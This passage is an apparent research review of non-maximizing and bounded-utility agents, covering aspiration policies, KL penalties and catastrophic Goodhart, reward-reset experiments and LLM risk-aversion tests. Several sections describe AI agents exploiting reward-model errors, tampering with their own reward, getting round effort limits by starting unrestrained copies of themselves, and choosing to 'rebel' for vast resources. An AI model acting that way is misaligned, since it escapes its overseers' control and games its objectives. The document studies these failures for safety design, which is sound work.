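*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that needs no baseline. It receives an "aspiration", a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of several measures. For a shopping task, the aspiration might be ten apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than €1 each on average. The agent has no reason to prefer one acceptable result to another.

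The agent first uses a model of the world to work out which expected totals it can still reach from each situation. It then chooses among actions, at random if necessary, with probabilities that keep the expected total within its aspiration. After seeing the result, it sets a new, still reachable aspiration for the rest of the task. Dima and colleagues prove that this method fulfils any achievable aspiration, provided the model is correct, the world has finitely many states and the agent never returns to a state it has left. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, so the method does not have to go through every possible plan.

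The guarantee applies to the average outcome, so individual outcomes can miss the aspiration. Suppose the bin agent has an even chance of receiving a delivery. With the delivery it can finish with anything from 80 to 160 paperclips, and without it with anything from 0 to 80. Its expected number can therefore be anything from 40 to 120, and an aspiration of 100 lies three quarters of the way along that range. In its simplest form, the method keeps the same relative position afterwards, so the agent aims for 140 paperclips if the delivery comes and 60 if it doesn't, which gives an average of 100.

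A second measure can fix this. If the user asks for an expected number between 90 and 110 and an expected squared gap of at most 200, the agent has to finish with 100 paperclips when the delivery comes and 80 when it doesn't.

An upper limit on the aspiration doesn't rule out extreme plans either. Suppose the user wants the chance of a full bin to be between 95% and 98%. The agent could build the vault 97% of the time and deliberately empty the bin otherwise, making the chance of a full bin about 97%. But the design does give the agent more plans to choose from, because many plans fulfil an aspiration, while usually only one or a few reach a maximum. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to add criteria that favour cautious actions. Those criteria are heuristics, so the proof covers the agent's performance of the task but not its caution.

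Their co-author Jobst Heitzig has since returned to an objective function, with a softer choice rule. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. The agent gives every action a negative score Q and chooses it with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β). An action that scores −1 is twice as likely as one that scores −2 if β is 1, and 1,024 times as likely if β is 10. An infinite β would make the agent a maximizer, so they keep it finite to avoid over-optimization. But the rule has no baseline of ordinary behaviour, so if a thousand extreme plans and one moderate plan have the same score, the agent will almost certainly choose an extreme one.

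### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers commonly train language models with a reward that another model has learned from people's judgements. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in this reward, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The language model then maximizes

E[U] − β × KL

where U is the learned reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, and β now sets the weight of the penalty.

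*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the errors in the reward have heavy tails, so that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², and all the extreme rewards are errors. A reward above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. If the trained model raises this to 1 in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least about 100, while its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0025 bits.

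With still higher rewards, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 144 bits.

A quantilizer is safe from this trick because it limits each output separately. With q = 0.01, it makes any output at most 100 times as likely, whereas the trained model makes the erroneous outputs 100 million times as likely. The divergence averages over all outputs, so it barely changes when a very rare output becomes far more likely.

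A ceiling on the reward also prevents this failure. If every reward lies between 0 and 10, raising the probability of some outputs to 1 in 10,000 adds at most 0.001 to the average. But the designer has to cap each reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward doesn't help, because the model can still raise that average with a few huge errors and then gains little from doing anything else. The satiated maximizer and the agent that maximizes min(E[x], 9) differ in the same way.

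A satisficer that picks at random among outputs above a reward threshold faces a similar problem. If errors in the reward are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold selects for errors. In the limit, the accepted outputs are no better on average than the reference policy's.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards have heavy tails by examining two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the distributions they sampled looked light-tailed, and only the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. When they searched for high-scoring text, scores rose only slightly while divergence rose a lot. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty improves results, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. They also tested only two small models, and later rewards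 may have heavier tails.

### The lazy agent that builds a tireless one

A reader of Pihlakas's post raised the most general objection to all these ways of making an agent stop, which is that the agent could delegate to a less restrained copy of itself. The agent in that example wants only its 100 paperclips, but it is "lazy", so every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. It won't build a fortress around the bin to make having the paperclips slightly more probable, because that would be too much work.

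A lazy agent can rent a server, copy its program and trained model there, and disable the code that makes it lazy. The copy then keeps working to raise the probability of reaching its goal from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond. One reader compares this to someone in debt who can't concentrate well enough to hold a desk job and decides to take a stimulant.

An agent with an effort cost makes a copy only if the copy adds more expected utility than the effort of making it subtracts. Suppose the agent is 98% sure of a full bin, each unit of effort subtracts 10^−3 from its utility, and making the copy takes ten units. The copy adds almost 0.02 and the effort subtracts 0.01, so the agent makes it. An agent that is already 99.5% sure would not, because the copy could add at most 0.005. If the copy then spends a billion units of effort, none of that effort reduces the original's utility. If the original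 did that work itself, it would lose a million units of utility, so it would never start.

The brake therefore has to cover what the agent builds, and none of the brakes above does so automatically.

| Brake | How an unrestrained copy can get past it |
|---|---|
| Effort cost | The agent pays for making the copy and not for the copy's work |
| Little search | "Start a copy" is a short plan, so a brief search may find it |
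| Short horizon | The agent gains from the copy's help tonight and ignores what the copy does next week |
| Quantilizer | The agent may start copies up to 1/q times as often as people in the baseline do |
| Aspirations | The copy may do anything that the chosen measures leave out |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | The penalty counts the few lines that start the copy and nothing that the copy writes |

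Pihlakas agrees this could happen, but he rejects the assumption that making the copy has no consequences for the main agent, because the main agent is responsible for whatever its sub-agent does and others will hold it accountable. He also thinks nobody should give a powerful agent a single objective. A properly built sub-agent would respect the main agent's other goals and treat wall-building as one means among several, with diminishing returns, so it would eventually stop building and turn to something else.

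These replies describe a well-designed agent, and they help only if the agent was designed that way. Accountability deters the agent if its objective gives weight to avoiding blame. Having several goals deters it if the fortress would harm one of them. Otherwise the reader's answer holds, and an agent with two goals can go to lunch while its copy builds the fortress. A copy that loses only the laziness will respect all the original's goals and still work without pause.

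Whether the lazy agent would also remove its own laziness depends on which effort it dislikes. If it dislikes all the effort it will ever make, it has a reason not to edit itself, because the edit would commit it to a great deal of future work. If it dislikes only the effort of the moment, the edit takes little effort and leads to better results. This question doesn't arise if the agent makes a copy, because the copy then does the work.

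Any choice rule survives self-modification only if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it. A satisficer fails this test because it accepts other rules as well as its own. A quantilizer does better because, as MIRI points out, maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is improbable under its baseline distribution.

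A quantilizer can still cause accidents, if rarely. If clerks start an unrestrained agent on one night in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so on at most one night in 10,000. A thousand such quantilizers could then start one every ten nights on average. Delegation is also no longer bizarre in an office where people hand tasks to AI agents every day.

A designer could instead penalize the agent for all the effort that anyone makes. The penalty would then include its copy's work, but the agent would also gain by switching off its colleagues' computers. To avoid this, the penalty has to cover only effort that would not have happened without the agent. That requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and if the agent supplies the estimate itself, it can reduce its penalty by claiming that someone else would have started the copy anyway.

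## Testing which property a trained agent has

An agent trained or instructed with a written objective may pursue something else. Suppose the bin agent learns by trial and error from a reward of min(x, 100), and the supply cupboard holds only 100 paperclips throughout its training. Because x never exceeds 100, a reward of x would have given the same values, so training doesn't favour an agent that aims for 100 paperclips over one that aims for as many as it can get. If someone later connects the agent to a warehouse, its behaviour will depend on how the learning algorithm generalized, which the formula doesn't determine.

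Even if training covers every amount, the learner may never find the behaviour that earns the most reward. A language model often receives its objective only as an instruction, without any training on it. Forethought calls current training techniques "blunt instruments" and presents its utility function 1 − e^(−αw) as an ideal that real systems would at best approximate. Finding out which property an agent has therefore requires observing its choices.

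### What each property predicts

The table below gives the predicted choices of six agents in four situations:

- More: the bin is certain to hold 100 paperclips, and someone offers a free 101st.
- Low gamble: the agent can have 50 paperclips for certain or a fair coin flip for 100 or none.
- High gamble: the agent can have 100 for certain or a fair coin flip for 50 or 150.
- Certainty: a free lock raises the chance of a full bin from 98% to 99.99%, and the bin is otherwise empty.

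| Agent | More | Low gamble | High gamble | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes x | takes it | indifferent | indifferent | takes the lock |
| Maximizes 1 − e^(−0.01x) | takes it | 50 | 100 | takes the lock |
| Maximizes min(x, 100) | indifferent | indifferent | 100 | takes the lock |
| Maximizes 1 if x ≥ 100, otherwise 0 | indifferent | coin flip | 100 | takes the lock |
| Maximizes −(x − 100)² | refuses it | 50 | 100 | takes the lock |
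| Accepts any average of at least 50 | either | either | either | either |

No two rows are the same, but a single column can mislead. For example, five of the six agents take the lock, including all three whose utility satiates.

Offering an agent a 101st paperclip tests whether it is satiated at 100 only if it is certain it already has 100. If an agent with utility min(x, 100) suspects a miscount, it takes the extra paperclip in case it has fewer than 100, and so looks insatiable.

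Indifference is also hard to recognize. An indifferent agent, a satisficer and an agent that acts at random may all take the extra paperclip about half the time. Reversing the order of the options helps identify a satisficer that takes the first acceptable one. A choice with an obvious answer, such as between 80 paperclips and 20, helps identify the random agent.

An agent with utility √x would give the same answers as one with 1 − e^(−0.01x), although only the second utility is bounded. The tester can distinguish them by offering a choice between 100 paperclips for certain and a 50% chance of a prize, otherwise nothing, and repeatedly raising the prize. The agent with √x switches to the gamble once the prize exceeds 400 paperclips, and an agent with ln(1 + x) switches once it exceeds 10,200. The agent with 1 − e^(−0.01x) never switches, because 100 paperclips give it 63% of its maximum utility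 and the gamble's expected utility is always below 50% of that maximum.

But no finite series of offers can prove that a ceiling exists. If a term of x/10^50 were added to that last utility function, the function would have no ceiling, yet the agent would still refuse every prize up to about 2.6 × 10^49 paperclips. It would accept larger ones.

Charging an agent for the lock can show whether anything limits its effort. If it buys the first improvement in certainty but declines a much smaller one at the same price, it is weighing costs against benefits. If it keeps buying at any price it can afford, it has no effective limit on its effort.

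Disturbances help distinguish agents that want 100 paperclips. If a colleague takes ten, the satiated maximizer and the setpoint agent both replace them, but if a colleague adds ten, only the setpoint agent of the two removes them. A feedback controller also removes the extra ten, so the tester has to introduce a new option, such as a lock, to find out whether the agent plans.

Finally, the tester has to repeat these tests over a long run, because an agent can behave correctly for dozens of steps before it fails.

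### A capped reward and an action that resets it

Metoyer tested how a standard learning algorithm responds to a homeostatic reward in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for solving either task ranges from 0.1 to 1 and is higher for faster solutions.

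Each agent also has three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The needs grow at every step, and the agent earns a reward when it relieves them. Because this reward is a fall in drive, it can never total more than 0.75 per episode.

Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step gives the agent the whole 0.75 at once. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each setting had 20 training runs of two million steps, each with a different random seed. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes towards the end of training.

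In the table, "normalized" means that the algorithm rescaled its estimates of how much better each action was than expected, separately for each small batch of experience.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalized | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
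| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, agents with the reset action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 seeds, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it.

A perfect maximizer of the same reward would have solved both tasks. An agent that fails the task earns no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75 however it manages its needs. At the growth rates in the table, Metoyer found a route that solves the task and earns at least 1.462 in every one of the 200 layouts examined for each task. The best of these routes used the reset action once or twice and then went to the goal. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

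The agents hardly learned any consistent behaviour, and their actions stayed close to random. An agent that picked among the seven actions at random would use the reset on 14% of steps. The trained DoorKey agents used it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer calls the result wireheading, a term for agents that tamper with their own reward, but concludes that it is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

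This could have happened because a random agent resets its needs about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps them low and probably accounts for most of the 0.75. The agent then has little to gain by managing its needs better, and the frequent small rewards may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer offers this as an untested hypothesis.

In DoorKey with normalization, agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 seeds. Adding the homeostatic reward, with slowly growing needs, raised this to 20 of 20. Adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1 of 20. The homeostatic reward was therefore useful until the agent could satisfy its needs without doing anything.

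Charging for the reset action brought the task back:

| Cost per use | Solved | Share of steps on which the median agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that a perfect maximizer would gain only 0.012 from the reset action at this growth rate, and would stop using it at a penalty of about 0.0114. Having the action available still prevented nearly every agent from learning the task, although a designer who looked only at incentives would have considered it almost harmless. A penalty of 0.1, about nine times the maximizer's threshold, restored learning in 20 of 20 seeds. Metoyer didn't test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the lowest sufficient penalty is unknown.

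The cap did affect farming, in which an agent repeats a rewarded event for its own sake. When Metoyer replaced the homeostatic reward with an uncapped bonus for each event, all 20 agents farmed it, with about 297 pick-ups and a total bonus of 77 per episode. In comparable runs, no agent with the capped reward farmed it. None of these runs used normalization.

With normalization, some DoorKey agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key even under the capped reward. None did so when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This behaviour didn't benefit the agents. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents that did this ended with a total of between −1.54 and −1.27 from their needs, because the two needs they neglected stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, and then almost all stopped.

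The evidence comes from one author, two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout. Other settings might have prevented the failure. The failed agents acted almost at random, so the most likely candidate is the entropy bonus, which rewards PPO for varying its actions. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. The failed ones included a formula for predicting which agents would farm and a prediction that agents would keep using the reset action at a penalty of 0.1, with only 3 of 20 solving the task. Metoyer made the comparison with a perfect maximizer after the experiments.

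The results are good evidence that a cap on reward doesn't ensure that a learner will do its task, even when doing the task yields the most reward. They are weak evidence about an agent that can plan, because such an agent could work out that it should reset its needs once or twice and then walk to the goal.

### Language models told to hold a target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models on objectives that the models received as instructions. At each step, a model read the current state and its latest reward, and answered with the amounts it wanted to consume. There were four tasks:

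- keep one quantity at a target while random changes disturb it
- keep two independent quantities at their targets
- divide a limited amount between two goals that both have diminishing returns
- harvest food from a supply that regrows.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran ten trials of 100 steps on every task with each of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Both models largely succeeded when they had one target, but with two targets they often consumed far too much of one quantity, even though the reward fell whenever a quantity moved further above its target.

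In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above one target at step 28, yet at step 31 it began to increase its consumption, from 15 units to 20, then 25, and so on with a few interruptions. At step 99 it chose 325 units and was almost 11,000 above the target. A 40-step test would have missed the failure in another trial, where it stayed close to both targets until step 42, then began to consume too much and finished 227 units above one of them.

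Diminishing returns didn't reliably lead to balance either. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten units to divide between two goals at each step. From step 11 it gave all ten to the first goal, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If each goal's reward were the logarithm of its total, another unit for the second goal would by then have been worth about seven times as much as another for the first. A hint to balance the goals improved results, but not in every trial. With the hint, GPT-4o mini split the units 5 and 5 at first, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and by step 6 it was giving everything to the second goal.

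*BioBlue* gives examples of failures but no overall failure rates, because it aims to illustrate the failures rather than rank models. Ten trials would give only a rough estimate anyway. If all ten had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% per trial, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if failures were equally likely at every step, a run of 1,000 steps would fail about 95% of the time.

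Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models fall back on unbounded maximization when they are confused or under strain. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers instead of responding to the current state. The examples fit the second explanation well. The sequences 15, 20, 25 and 5–5, 4–6, 3–7 look like number series that the model continued. In another trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 0 or 7 for a while.

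The first GPT-4o mini example also fits poorly with a general desire for more. In the steps that *BioBlue* prints, the model kept one quantity within ten units of its target while the other kept growing. An agent that wanted as much as possible of both would have raised both. Hiding the model's earlier answers and showing it only the current state could help separate the explanations. If the runaway consumption stopped, copying those answers would be the more likely cause.

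Models also failed through neglect. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models sometimes stopped correcting the random changes in one quantity, and once in both. Some trials went well until the end.

These results show that a model told to hold a target may not keep holding it. They don't show which utility function, if any, describes the model. Success with one target also doesn't show whether a model plans or follows a simple feedback rule, because the models could only choose amounts and had no lock to buy. Both models date from 2024, so current models may do better.

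*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) gives agents more ways to act, in a set of benchmarks where they move around a grid. Its eight main environments cover homeostasis, diminishing returns, sustainable use of resources and sharing with other agents. They can expose failures that the text tasks leave out, such as using up a shared supply or ignoring a safety constraint. But when an agent on a grid misses its target, it may have failed to find its way. *BioBlue* leaves out movement to avoid this problem. It also mentions early signs that language models and standard reinforcement learning agents share some weaknesses on the grid benchmarks.

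### Gambles at low and high stakes

Some current language models are mildly cautious about gambles, and more so when the stakes are higher. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums for gambles with average payoffs between $10 and $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had premiums of about 5% of the average payoff at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, and its premium reached about 8%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

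This pattern is very different from the one Forethought recommends. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) values a coin flip for $20 or nothing at $9.50, which is also a premium of 5%, but it values a coin flip for $20 million or nothing at only about $69, a premium of more than 99.99%. This agent and Claude Opus 5 would therefore look much the same on gambles with an expected value of $10, but very different on gambles with an expected value of $10 million.

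*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* concludes that no experiment at a single scale can characterize a model's attitude to risk. It gives the example of a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who tests a model on a small sum before giving it the full portfolio, which the model may then manage more cautiously than the manager wants. One possible reason is that models imitate people, who also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise.

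Developers can change an agent's risk attitudes at low stakes with little fine-tuning. Forethought cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on just 32 examples led GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices and describe itself as risk-averse. But safety depends on choices with far larger prizes, which developers can't offer in training. Gambles with small prizes also can't show whether utility has a ceiling.

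Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on gambles with prizes of at most $100. They then gave it simplified choices between cooperating, for a likely but modest payment, and rebelling, for a less likely but astronomically large one. Because the largest prizes far exceeded the world economy, they instructed the model to treat the dollar figures as standing for equally vast quantities of resources.

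| Training method | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Activation steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers) | 39% |

The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in two other model families, but they consider the results too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe. If a system had an independent 70% chance of cooperating in each such choice, it would cooperate in all of ten choices less than 3% of the time.

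A 70% rate also doesn't fit any single utility function with a low ceiling, because an agent with such a function would cooperate whenever the payment was likely and large enough. The trained model seems to have a strong tendency towards caution rather than a fixed preference. Forethought hopes that such a tendency would be enough, but it would still have to hold almost every time the model had a real opportunity to rebel.

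Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of producing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Recognizing a risk-averse answer is easier than giving one, so the result mainly shows that developers could score such answers accurately during training.

The caution partly spread to other goods, including computing time, lives saved and money belonging to a user. This is encouraging for a developer who wants general caution, but it complicates Thornley's comparison with hedge fund traders. A model that doesn't distinguish its own money from its user's may turn down gambles the user wants it to take.

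Longer training on a written character description may help. Dhoot and colleagues found that this method can produce risk aversion in situations unlike those in training, and that the amount of training text mattered far more than anything else they varied. They tested models from two families, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and left open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for developers to buy a system's cooperation.

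One could test coherence by offering the same gamble in different words and at different scales, then checking whether one value of α fits all the answers. Even if one value fits, answers to hypothetical questions are limited evidence of how a system would act with a real chance to seize resources. Given such a chance, the system might also choose caution because it suspects a test.

### Capped rewards in training from human feedback

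When developers train a language model from human feedback, they could cap the reward model's score so that any score above 7 counts as 7. This removes the extra reward for answers that the reward model mistakenly scores far above 7, but it limits only the training reward and doesn't by itself give the trained model a goal that satiates. A model trained on capped scores can still try to make as many paperclips as possible when asked only to fill a bin with them.

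A cap also doesn't guarantee that training updates shrink as answers approach it. Metoyer notes that GRPO, an algorithm for training language models, normalizes rewards within each group of sampled answers, usually by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers reach the cap of 7 and the last scores 6.99. After normalization, the seven receive about 0.38 each and the last receives about −2.65. These values would be the same if the last answer had scored 0. If all eight answers reach the cap, the normalized rewards are all zero and no longer drive updates.

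Metoyer also speculates that a language model's assessment of its own work could crowd out a rare task reward under GRPO, much as the reset action may have done in DoorKey. The grid-world data provide no direct evidence for this.

Another approach changes how training combines rewards across answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with a measure of risk, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. The paper tests this method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, in three text-generation tasks. The resulting models produced fewer of the worst outputs after negative or toxic prompts than ordinarily trained models, and also did better over all prompts.

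This is risk aversion about the reward an answer receives during training. A model could learn it perfectly and still accept every gamble with money. To find out whether it carries over, one would have to offer the trained model gambles like those of Zhang and colleagues.

To test capped rewards directly, a tester would train two copies of one model on the same data and cap the reward for only one. People or a separate reward model would then judge the answers, because the original reward model's scores can't be used to find its own errors. This would show whether the cap improves answers. To learn whether it also changes what the model pursues, the tester would have to give both copies the bin task and offer them gambles, locks and more paperclips.

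The same design could test another of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's explanations. They suspect that language models neglect one of two goals because developers add up separate training scores without first applying a concave function to each. They note that a 2022 Anthropic paper weighted helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on the plain sum of the scores and another on the sum after applying a concave function to each score, then run both on the two-target task. If the second copy held both targets for longer, this would support their explanation. If both failed in the same way, the cause would more likely lie elsewhere, such as in the habit of copying earlier answers.
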